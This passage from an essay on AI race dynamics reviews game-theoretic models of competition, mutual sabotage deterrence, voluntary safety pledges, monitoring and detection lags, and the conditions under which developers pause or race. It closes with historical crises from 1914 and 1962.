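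*Against racing to AGI* also warns that MAIM could become dangerously unstable if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. States could then threaten only missile strikes. This is awkward for AI safety because safety policies call for developers to protect their models from theft, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Some security measures might prevent theft without preventing all sabotage, but strict controls on who can enter a developer's buildings and networks make both harder.

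In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM against critics such as the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that capable states would probably threaten sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. The framework is meant to add stabilising measures that turn this impulse into deterrence.

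If states rejected mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), they might still sabotage one another's projects, with less warning and no shared understanding of where the limits were. But the impulse to attack isn't enough to create stable deterrence. States would also need a limit that both sides recognise and a way to check whether it has been crossed. Without these, they may face the risk of attack without gaining much restraint.

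### When progress outruns the response

Even a visible line and a believable threat will fail if the response takes too long. Suppose a rival has 12 months to stop a project after it crosses the line. The rival needs two months to detect the breach, one to decide what to do and one to prepare. The table shows what happens if the project speeds up but the response doesn't.

| Speed of the project | Time available | Time the response takes | Result |
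|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 months | 4 months | 8 months to spare |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months to spare |
| Four times as fast | 3 months | 4 months | 1 month too late |

The second row roughly matches the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. The spare time shrinks faster than the project speeds up, because the response still takes four months.

In the last row, the racing state can achieve a *fait accompli*. Stalin hoped North Korea would win before American reinforcements arrived, and a state with a fast AI project could hope to finish before its rivals were ready to act. Reiter and Poast argue that a quick conquest can strengthen the attacker's defences and so discourage a counterattack. Superintelligence could do this far more effectively if its owner used it to protect the project and disable rivals' weapons. The threat of sabotage might then give the racing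 state a reason to speed up, since it would be safest once it had finished.

The threatening state could save time by deciding in advance. In the example, if it had already approved and prepared its response, it would need only the two months for detection, and would act with a month to spare even against the fastest project. Schelling describes a Norwegian directive of 1949 that ordered officers to mobilise if the country came under armed attack, whether or not the government told them to, and to treat any order to stop as false. He thought such arrangements could help deterrence but also be quite dangerous. The Norwegian officers would have recognised an invasion, but a government that approved sabotage in advance might launch it because it misunderstood a training run, with little time for anyone to correct the mistake.

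A state could also move its red line earlier, which would threaten more projects that are harmless, or attack on suspicion before anyone had crossed the line. The racing state can foresee this, so it has a reason to conceal its progress. Concealment gives its rival worse information and makes an attack on weak evidence more likely.

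## Whether restraint can survive a short race

Promises of mutual restraint and threats of sabotage can both fail in a short race, because a developer that cheats may win before retaliation hurts it. Race models support this worry about retaliation, but they give much less support to the stronger claim that restraint is hopeless in a short race.

### Safe and careless developers

*To regulate or not* models two developers working through W rounds towards supremacy in some field of AI. Each round, they share an income b from their existing products. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. Safe work costs c per round and moves at speed 1, while careless work avoids that cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1, so it takes only W/s rounds. But a careless developer runs a risk p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. A developer that is careless only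 half the time runs half the risk.

In this model, 100 virtual developers meet in pairs. They tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something different, but none of them works out the best plan. One strategy tends to replace another if it would earn more when the two were equally common, a condition game theorists call risk dominance.

In a short race the prize is so large compared with the income from each round that the income hardly matters. Two safe developers each win half the prize over W rounds, or B/2W per round. Two careless ones finish sooner but keep their winnings only if they escape disaster, so each can expect (1 − p)sB/2W. Both are therefore better off working safely if

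p > 1 − 1/s

Safe work needs a higher risk than that in order to spread. A safe developer wins half the prize against another safe one and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a safe one and half against another careless one, so it collects three halves where the safe developer collects one. Safe work spreads only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If carelessness makes a developer 50 per cent faster, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers work safely without any agreement, because carelessness puts their own winnings at too much risk. Between the thresholds, they would all earn more if they all worked safely, but carelessness still spreads. With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent, because a single careless developer can take the prize from all the others.

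*To regulate or not* concludes that regulators should not intervene when the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, because carelessness is then better for everyone. This is much weaker than the rest of its advice. "Everyone" includes only the developers, because the model does not count harm to the public. The model also scores developers by their earnings per round, so finishing early is a gain in itself. If they cared about their total winnings instead, s would drop out of both conditions. Mutual safety would then be better for them at any risk of disaster, but carelessness would still spread at risks up to two-thirds.

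### One short race and one long one

A developer can also reciprocate, which is the simplest form of conditional restraint. It works safely in the first round, then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

Suppose the shared income is 4 per round, safe work costs 1, careless work moves at a speed of 1.5, the prize is 10,000 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. The table gives the first-named developer's average earnings per round in races of 100 and one million rounds.

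| Pairing | 100 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| Safe against careless | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Careless against safe | 61.0 | 0.97 |
| Careless against careless | 30.8 | 0.80 |
| Reciprocator against careless | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Careless against reciprocator | 60.8 | 0.81 |

In the short race, a developer that always works safely earns a total of 51.6 from meeting one opponent of each kind, while a careless one earns 91.8. Reciprocity barely helps, since a reciprocator earns 53 (51 against its own kind) and a careless developer still earns 91.6 when facing reciprocators.

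In the long race, unconditional safety still loses, by 1.6 to 1.8. But a reciprocator earns 3.0 against a careless developer's 1.6, so conditional restraint spreads.

Retaliation works by reducing the careless developer's income from 2.4 per round to 2. Over the 67 rounds it needs to finish the short race, it loses about 26, which is small compared with the prize of 10,000. In the long race, it needs about 667,000 rounds and loses about 267,000. The reciprocator also falls behind in the first round, before it knows what its rival is doing, and never catches up, so in a short race that round decides who gets the prize.

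The published payoffs overstate how well the reciprocator does, because they leave out its risk of disaster even after it starts copying its careless rival. *To regulate or not* also includes a version in which a disaster wipes out both players' earnings. In that version, the reciprocator's payoff in the long race falls from 2.0 to 0.8 and its total falls to 1.8, which is still higher than 1.6.

The thresholds follow from algebra, but simulations are needed to find how common each behaviour becomes. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, set the risk of disaster at 75 per cent. Careless developers made up 81 per cent of the population in a short race, and between 13 and 20 per cent in two long ones.

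The risk of being found out also does little to discourage carelessness in the short race. Even when discovery cost a careless developer many rounds of income instead of one, the outcome was the same, because discovery did not affect the prize. A company that worries only about bad publicity and lost customers faces much the same incentives.

With the numbers above, reciprocity starts to win at about 2,900 rounds, or about 20,000 if reciprocators share the risk of disaster. Whether a race is too short for reciprocity in this model depends on how the prize, spread over the remaining rounds, compares with ordinary income. A company that already earns a lot from its current models has more to lose from retaliation than one funded mainly by investors, even if both expect the race to end in the same year.

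The length of a race also depends partly on what people believe about it. The journal version of *To regulate or not* warns that believing in a race can create one, and the 2019 version adds that announcing that human-level AI is imminent could make developers move faster and take less care. Developers who say the race will end in a year or two may be making their own conditional promises harder for rivals to believe.

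### A pledge with a penalty

If retaliation is too slow in a short race, developers could agree on a penalty beforehand. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds this option to the short race. Before the race starts, each developer can offer to pledge to work safely in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both join, and a developer that joins and then cuts corners can be punished. A developer that refuses to join can cut corners without being punished.

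The penalty for breaking the pledge is a loss of speed, not a fine. In one version, the partner that kept the pledge imposes the penalty and slows itself down by doing so. In the other, an outside body such as the European Union or the United Nations imposes it without slowing the partner that kept the pledge.

In the main version of the model, a developer that refuses to join can't exploit a rival that was willing to, because the rival then cuts corners too. With the payoffs from the short race, two developers that join and keep their word earn 51 each, ignoring any small cost of joining. If one refuses, both cut corners and earn 30.8 each, so the refuser doesn't get the 61 it would have earned by cutting corners against a safe rival. As long as the penalty deters cheating, the prisoner's dilemma becomes something close to an assurance game.

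Han and colleagues give no formula for the smallest penalty that works, but the same payoffs allow a rough estimate. Suppose an outside body slows a pledge-breaker from 1.5 to 1.25. Breaking the pledge against a partner that keeps it would then earn about 51, the same as keeping it. That penalty wouldn't deter a developer that thinks its partner is just as likely to cheat. At 1.25, a cheater still finishes ahead of a safe partner, so each has reason to cheat in case the other does. To remove that reason, the penalty has to slow a cheater by more than 0.5, so that it no longer finishes first.

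The simulations tested penalties of 0.5 and 1 imposed by an outside body. Both reduced carelessness in races where developers would be better off safe, but the smaller one was less effective. When partners did the punishing, the result also depended on how much speed they gave up to do it. A partner that gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1 from the cheat moves at 0.7 while the cheat moves at 0.5, so the partner wins. A partner that has to give up 1 stops. When punishing required giving up this much speed, some simulated developers joined the pledge and then cheated.

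The alternative to this pledge was a compulsory rule that punished all careless developers, whether or not they had promised anything. That rule sometimes suppressed carelessness in low-risk races, where carelessness is beneficial in the model. With a voluntary pledge, developers in those races didn't join. In the more dangerous races where safety needed support, the pledge also left less carelessness than the compulsory rule when punishment was expensive, because careless developers who refused to pledge no longer had safe rivals to exploit.

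The case for voluntary joining depends on the same narrow idea of welfare as before. If a disaster would mainly hurt the public, developers who opt out of a low-risk race remove protection from other people. The case for a penalty is stronger. The published version of the paper concludes that a voluntary approach needs some form of enforcement to be effective, and no rival or outside body could slow Anthropic down if it broke its old promise to pause.

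These results all come from simulations of pairs of developers, and they assume that someone notices a breach after one round and can impose the penalty immediately. In practice, an authority might have to suspend a training run or cut off computing power, and a company close to finishing would have a strong incentive to contest the decision until it was too late to affect the race.

### When disaster strikes everyone

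In Han's model, a high enough risk of disaster restrains developers because a careless developer loses its own winnings. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that we can't expect the same restraint when the disaster would hurt the loser of the race as much as the winner. This contradicts the common intuition that nobody would race towards something that might kill everyone.

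Two developers are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Let V be its value, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each developer, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

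The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both lines because the follower suffers the disaster too. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of leading:

(1 − 2S)πV − I

If S is below one half, leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π). D cancels out of this comparison, so the severity of the disaster does not affect it. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires V to be greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). When V is between these two thresholds, a developer would rather deploy than let its rival do so, although it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It widens as the disaster gets worse, because the second threshold rises with D.

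Suppose AGI is worth 30, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. Tan's comparison leaves out the last column, which gives the payoff if neither developer deploys.

| Cost of disaster to each | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 0 |

Deploying first is better than coming second by 14 in both rows, even though the disaster is ten times worse in the second row. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire can expect to avoid the war. In that case, D appears in only one of the two payoffs, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

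The likelihood of disaster still affects the decision, even though its severity cancels out, because a leader whose AI fails doesn't get the prize. If the chance of safety fell from 80 to 30 per cent, the prize would be worth 9 on average but cost 10 to pursue, so the developer would rather come second. Evidence that AGI is likely to go wrong could therefore slow a race, even if evidence about the scale of the damage would not.

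### What the cancellation assumes

The algebra is correct, but it compares deploying with only one alternative, letting the rival deploy. In each row of the table, both developers do better if neither deploys than if either one does, so a developer that expected its rival to wait would wait too.

Suppose that if the developer waits, there is a chance q that its rival deploys, and otherwise nobody does. If the follower gets nothing, deploying first is better only when

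q > 1 − (πV − I)/((1 − π)D)

If a disaster would cause a loss of 100, the developer should deploy if it thinks its rival is more than 30 per cent likely to deploy. If the loss would be 1,000, that threshold rises to 93 per cent. A more severe disaster therefore does deter deployment, unless the developer is almost certain that its rival will go ahead. A believable commitment by the rival would lower the developer's estimate of that chance, which is what early limits are meant to do.

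Tan discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which similarly found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they modelled developers choosing whether to start a race, whereas the developers in his model are already in one and take each other's acceleration for granted. That may describe the present race well, but it means he assumes the rival's determination rather than explaining it.

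A better reason to fear that waiting would break down is that each developer may want to deploy just before the other. If both expect AGI to become valuable enough to deploy on its merits, each may keep planning an earlier deployment to go first, until one deploys far too early. But Tan's thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, so they do not establish that this would happen. The comparison also gives both developers the same chance of a safe outcome. It therefore leaves out the possibility that a joint pause would buy time to make AGI safer, even though safety improves with time elsewhere in the model.

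If the developers trust themselves more than each other, severity matters again, and the developer most worried about catastrophe has the strongest reason to hurry. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. The advantage of going first then grows by a tenth of D, which is 10 for the smaller disaster and 100 for the larger. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their companies' speed in roughly this way.

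Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, won't slow the race by itself, because developers would mainly learn from it that D is large. To slow the race, it would have to lead to a change in the rules. Amodei's response to the attack on Hugging Face fits that prediction, since he called for shared limits and then a law instead of stopping Anthropic's work unilaterally.

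### How much the runner-up gets

The race looks hopeless in both models partly because the winner takes everything. In the short race from Han's model, if the runner-up received slightly more than a quarter of the prize, safe work would start to spread and the dilemma would disappear without any pledge or punishment.

In Tan's model, the follower needs a larger share. For the disaster in which each developer loses 100, the follower must get at least 40 per cent of AGI's value for the leader to wait until deployment is good for the two of them together. For the disaster in which each loses 1,000, the follower must get about 49 per cent. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share the profits. Developers would have to sign it before they knew who was winning, and the winner would have to be unable to walk away from it, which would be hard to ensure if AGI gives its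 owner the power Tan expects.

The alternative is for each developer to post a bond that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the bond should be twice each developer's loss from the disaster, or 200 in the smaller example. That calculation assumes the leader forfeits the bond only if its AI proves unsafe. If the developer forfeited it whenever it deployed without a certificate, as Tan's description of the scheme requires, 40 would be enough. No company could post a large enough bond for an existential disaster, but a smaller one would still raise the threshold for deployment. Unlike with a public promise, someone else would already hold the money when the developer was tempted to break its commitment.

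Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing because AGI would let its owner dominate every field, including military power. This is a forecast about a technology nobody has built, and so far Chinese developers have stayed in the race despite trailing the American frontier by about seven months. But if a developer believes that second place is worthless, even wrongly, its rivals will struggle to reassure it without promising to share the winner's gains.

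## Whether rivals stop when they can see each other

In Tan's account, developers race because each treats the other's speed as fixed. If they could watch each other, one might stop when it saw the other stop, and most plans for pacing AI rely on something like this. But in an early model of the race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the danger of disaster grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

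### Learning who is ahead

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a weak team can win by dropping its precautions when µ is small.

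A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
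| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. If it lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, the gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(ne), which gives complete safety in the first column and a safety level of one half in the second.

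Once the teams know everyone's capability, the team in second place can work out how far it must cut its precautions to win. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.1 ahead with a safety level of 0.5. The other team can win with a safety level just under 0.4, which gives it almost a 40 per cent chance of success, while losing would give it nothing. The leader expects this and lowers its own safety level. The undercutting stops only when the leader's safety level has fallen to 0.1, the size of its lead, and the risk of disaster is then 90 per cent. A leader that is a full point ahead can be completely safe and still win.

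So the danger comes mostly from discovering that the race is close. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study states that face a similar trade-off. They find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects, since some rivals discover that they are close and compete more, while others discover that they are far apart and compete less. The second column of the table shows a case where information helps. Teams that know everyone's capability take fewer risks than teams that know only their own, because a clear leader can be more careful once it knows it is far ahead.

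Keeping teams ignorant is not much use as a policy, though. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies now test their models constantly. The researchers also concede that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. They also advise reducing enmity and encouraging teams to merge. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first column rise to 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

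A bigger limitation is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can slow down, watch whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if the rival doesn't.

### Why a rival answers a stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask how far two firms will go if each can see the other stop.

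Both firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and neither can restart. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good, with a hazard rate that depends on the more advanced firm's technology. The danger ends once both have stopped, as if the disaster lay at some unknown level of technology that neither firm had reached.

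Suppose one firm has already stopped and the other is deciding whether to go on for a short time dt. Let π be its current profit, π′ the rate at which that profit grows as it advances, r the rate at which it discounts the future, and λ the hazard. Stopping now is worth π/r. Going on for dt and then stopping is worth

π dt + (1 − r dt − λ dt)(π + π′ dt)/r ≈ π/r + (π/r)(π′/π − λ) dt

So continuing development is worthwhile only while π′/π, the proportional gain in profit, is greater than the hazard. If another month of development would permanently raise profits by 3 per cent but carried a 2 per cent risk of losing everything, the firm would continue. It would stop once the monthly risk reached 3 per cent.

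Fudenberg and Koh prove that two firms that are level in the race never go past the first point at which the proportional gain equals the hazard. If one firm stops there, the other has no reason to go further alone and stops immediately. The first firm can foresee this, so it knows that stopping will end the race. Continuing would not be worthwhile even if its rival had stopped, and it is worse when the rival is also advancing. The firms only need to see each other and trust each other to act sensibly, so no promise or penalty is required.

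This ceiling may still be much too high for the firms' own good. In one of the paper's examples, the firms share a prize that grows with their technology. With illustrative values, another unit of technology raises a firm's profit at a rate of 80 per cent when the two firms are level, of which 30 points come from a bigger prize and 50 from a larger share of it. The hazard starts at 20 per cent and grows at a rate of 40 per cent per unit of technology. It equals the gain at 3.47 units, which is the ceiling.

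If the firms could bind themselves to stop at the same moment, they would stop at about 1.01 units, because the 50 points of market share that each gains come from the other. They can't reach that result just by watching each other, because if both planned to stop at 1.01, either could do better by continuing alone after the other had stopped for good. Even a firm whose rival had never advanced would go on to 1.91, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the leading firm always gets at least that far. In this example, visibility prevents an endless race, but a binding agreement would stop development much earlier.

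### When the news is slow

Firms rarely learn at once that a rival has stopped, so *Racing to Ruin* adds a detection lag of random length. During the lag, the other firm keeps advancing, which reduces the profits of the firm that stopped first and prolongs the danger.

The paper illustrates this with a race already so dangerous that each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did too. A disaster would strike after one unit of time on average. In multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time, the outcome is worth 10 to each firm if both stop immediately, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 to a firm that stops if its rival never does.

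If the lag averages more than 15 units, racing forever is an equilibrium. With a shorter lag, both firms always stop eventually. The threshold is long compared with the one unit expected before a disaster because the first firm to stop gains a great deal if its rival finds out before the disaster. Even a 6 per cent chance of that makes stopping worthwhile.

When firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, each is instead tempted to stop second. The firm that holds out gains a small lead before it notices its rival's stop. Faster detection shrinks that lead but not the loss from both firms delaying, so neither holds out for long. Fudenberg and Koh find that, once detection is fast, the firms overshoot the ceiling on average by an amount at most roughly proportional to the detection lag.

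### When the rival may never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational. The paper then allows for a chance that the rival is a "crazy" type that will never stop, whatever it sees. A developer could have this worry about a sane rival too, because a rival that believes second place is worthless would behave in much the same way.

There are two ways for rational firms to stop. They can both stop on a date they both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out. Stopping on a shared date usually takes less trust, because neither firm has to wait for news to reach the other. This gives three zones:

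- With low trust, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- With medium trust, stopping on a shared date and racing forever are both equilibria.
- With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to hold out. The chance that two rational firms race forever then has an upper limit, which falls to a quarter each time the odds that a firm is rational double.

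Faster detection doesn't always help, because although it makes stopping first less risky, it also reduces what a firm loses by ignoring the shared date and waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. The table gives a firm's expected payoffs in the example above when it thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational (odds of 0.09). The first two payoff columns assume that a rational rival stops on the date.

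| Average detection lag | Stop on the shared date | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 unit | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 units | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a lag of 4 units, a firm does best to stop on the shared date if it expects a rational rival to do the same. With a lag of 1 unit, it would rather wait for confirmation that the rival has stopped. A rational rival makes the same calculation, so neither stops on the date. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so the firms race to disaster. With a lag of half a unit, stopping first is better than racing. In this example, the shared date fails when the average lag falls below about 2.3 units, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56.

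This warning about half-finished monitoring is valid, but only for a narrow range of beliefs. A firm that sees more than about a 12 per cent chance that its rival is rational never falls into the gap. The improvement at the other end is also modest at first. With an 8 per cent chance of a rational rival and a half-unit lag, the upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever is still about 90 per cent. These percentages are specific to this example, in which stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

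Perfect monitoring also cannot replace trust altogether. Even with instant news, the firms would race to disaster in every equilibrium if each thought there was less than about a 5 per cent chance that its rival was rational. This gives some support to those who worry that Anthropic damaged trust when it dropped its promise to pause, because better monitoring would not necessarily make up for the loss.

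### When firms can pause and resume

An AI company that pauses can start again, and so can firms in Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In this model, firms that pace stay level with the safety threshold, which rises at rate g, and face no hazard. Until a disaster strikes, each extra unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and each extra unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit at rate β.

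For two firms that start level on the threshold and face a constant hazard λ above it, the value of each course, in multiples of current profit, is

Both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

With r = 0.3, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 and racing is worth 1/(0.1 + λ), where λ is the hazard. The two are equal when λ is 0.10. Both firms prefer to race when λ is 0.05, because racing is then worth 6.67, and both prefer to pace when λ is 0.15, because racing is then worth 4.

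Comparing these values tells us which outcome both firms would like, but not which one they will get. For that, Fudenberg and Koh derive two cutoffs. Joint pacing can be an equilibrium only if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and joint racing only if it is at most (1 − g)α. With these numbers, the cutoffs are 0.10 and 0.25. (If the hazard rises as firms get further above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

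| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | A leader paces alone | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 5 | 2.86 | Racing |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | 2.86 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.86 | Pacing |

The fourth column assumes that a rival keeps racing but would take a long time to catch up with the leader.

The lower cutoff equals the break-even point because a firm can always guarantee itself the value of racing. Its rival can't go faster than full speed, so it can't make racing worth less. So if racing is worth more than pacing, each firm will abandon a joint pause.

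The upper cutoff is higher because a firm loses more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that slows alone from full speed to the pace of safety loses growth of 0.25 per unit of time. If its rival slows down too, the firm regains 0.15 because the rival does less damage to its profits, leaving a net loss of 0.10. At a hazard of 0.15, slowing down is worth a loss of 0.10 but not 0.25. At 0.30, the danger is so great that a leader would gain by slowing down alone, even though its rival would use the time to catch up.

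Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but each does better by racing if it expects the other to race. In an example with different numbers, Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader that slows down and resumes racing when its rival draws level earns only about 1.5 per cent less than one that races throughout, but that is enough to keep a firm racing.

Faster safety research can rule out joint racing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.10, and a hazard of 0.15 would be high enough to prevent it. Faster safety research helps less if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, because racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

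The model's firms care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. They also show that cooperation between firms can be unsafe. At a hazard of 0.15 in the example above, both firms could earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing, but this would expose everyone else to risk.

### How long a firm can hide its progress

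AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may find out late that a company has broken a pause. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the capability is hidden from the rival and produces neither profit nor risk.

Suppose both firms are pacing and one secretly speeds up. Its rival continues to pace until the first of the secret progress is deployed, then races forever. By then, the cheat has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, and it never loses it. At a hazard of 0.15, with the same numbers as before, cheating is worth

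10 − 6e^(−0.1L)

where L is the lag. Cheating is worth 4 if the rival notices at once, 4.57 with a lag of one unit, and 5.09 with a lag of two. Pacing is worth 5, so the pause holds only if the lag is no longer than 1.82 units.

The maximum tolerable lag rises steeply with the danger, from 0.34 units at a hazard of 0.11 to 4.62 at 0.20. Pacing can be sustained at any lag once the hazard exceeds 0.25, but no amount of visibility will sustain it below 0.10. Monitoring therefore matters most when firms consider the danger only just serious enough to justify slowing down.

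If one unit were a year, the tolerable lag of 1.82 units would be about 22 months, far longer than the roughly two months that American companies keep their best models in-house, according to ChinaTalk. But if AI made every rate in the example ten times higher, the tolerable lag would fall to a little over two months. Speeding up the race can therefore break a pause even if companies become no more secretive.

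A company can gain from committing to reveal its internal progress, because this makes its rival more willing to pace its own development. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could be a way to make this commitment.

### Why visibility helps in one model and hurts in another

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are, which shows them only how close the race is, and they can't respond to what their rivals do. In the two later models, firms see their rivals' behaviour over time and can respond to it. A single published test score provides the kind of information teams have in the first model, while a regular series of scores is closer to what firms see in the later ones, because it also shows whether a company is still speeding up.

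This suggests that monitors should focus on companies' conduct. An inspector could confirm, without revealing how good a company's latest model is, that the company has not started a large training run. Rivals would then know that the company was keeping to the pause, but would learn less about whether cutting a few corners on safety could win them the race. None of the three papers models this arrangement, and a company might still want to know how far behind it would be if the pause broke down.

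Whether a shared disaster deters anyone also depends on the model. In Tan's race, the severity of the disaster cancels out of a firm's decision because somebody deploys either way. In *Racing to Ruin*, one firm's stop can lead its rival to stop too, so stopping can prevent the disaster. If the rival is certain never to stop, the result is much like Tan's. With the profit formula from the trust example, racing is then worth 1/(r + λ − α + β) and stopping is worth 1/(r + λ + β), so racing is always worth more, however high the hazard. The difference between the two models therefore comes from whether they assume that the rival will never stop.

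Deterrence also depends on whether stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version of their first model in which reaching a given level of technology creates a permanent risk, even if both firms then stop. In this version, a firm stops only when its proportional gain is at most λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard grows as technology advances.

Suppose the gain is 0.15, r is 0.1 and λ′ is 0.04. With a hazard of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.2, so the firm stops. With a hazard of 0.3, the right-hand side falls to 0.1, so the firm carries on. The higher hazard makes the firm less cautious because it leaves the firm less of a future to protect. So companies that think existing AI already puts everyone in serious danger might be harder to stop, unless a pause gives safety research time to reduce that danger.

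### What a commitment adds when racing and pacing are both stable

A developer might try to lead by example and promise to pace no matter what its rival does. At a hazard of 0.15, the rival would then earn 10 by racing and 5 by pacing. The rival would therefore race, and the developer would get 2, half of what it would earn if both raced. The payoffs over the whole contest are those of a prisoner's dilemma, so an unconditional promise fails here for the same reason as before.

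A conditional commitment works much better. If the developer paces for as long as its rival does, and races forever once it sees a breach, a rival that races gets 4 instead of 10. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can keep both sides pacing if pacing is worth at least as much as racing and the hazard is no higher than the upper cutoff. As in the one-off prisoner's dilemma, the threat to race is only a warning. But here the developer doesn't need a penalty to make it pace, since pacing is its best reply to a rival that will pace as long as the developer does.

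The commitment creates a shared expectation. Both firms need to know that they are playing the pacing equilibrium, what speed counts as pacing, and when pacing starts. A public statement might settle this between firms that already trust each other, which supports Schulman's reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. With less trust, the developer also needs to convince its rival that it is the kind of company that stops. A costly signal could help, and a record of kept promises would help too.

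Below this middle range, at a hazard under 0.10, the firms prefer racing even to a perfectly reliable joint pause, so neither would gain from a mutual promise to pause. If the public still wanted them to slow down, a government would have to impose the limit.

The firms also have to agree in time. Suppose the hazard is 0.15 and both firms have already passed the safety threshold. If they pause, the danger continues until safety catches up. If that would take longer than about one unit of time, each firm is better off if both keep racing than if both pause. At a hazard of 0.30, they would accept a wait of up to 2.3 units. Two firms that would willingly have kept to a limit at the threshold may therefore not want to return to it once they are well past it.

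## What short decision times did in 1914 and 1962

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models always work out their best reply, however quickly their rivals move. Political leaders need time to think and consult, but in a crisis they may get very little. In the summer of 1914, Europe's governments went from a local ultimatum to a general war in 12 days. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other for 13 days over nuclear missiles in Cuba and avoided war. Leaders in both crises had made plans and commitments beforehand, and a lot depended on whether anyone could still stop those plans and commitments from being carried out.

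### Attacking out of fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could drive each other into a war that neither wanted. In his example, a man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

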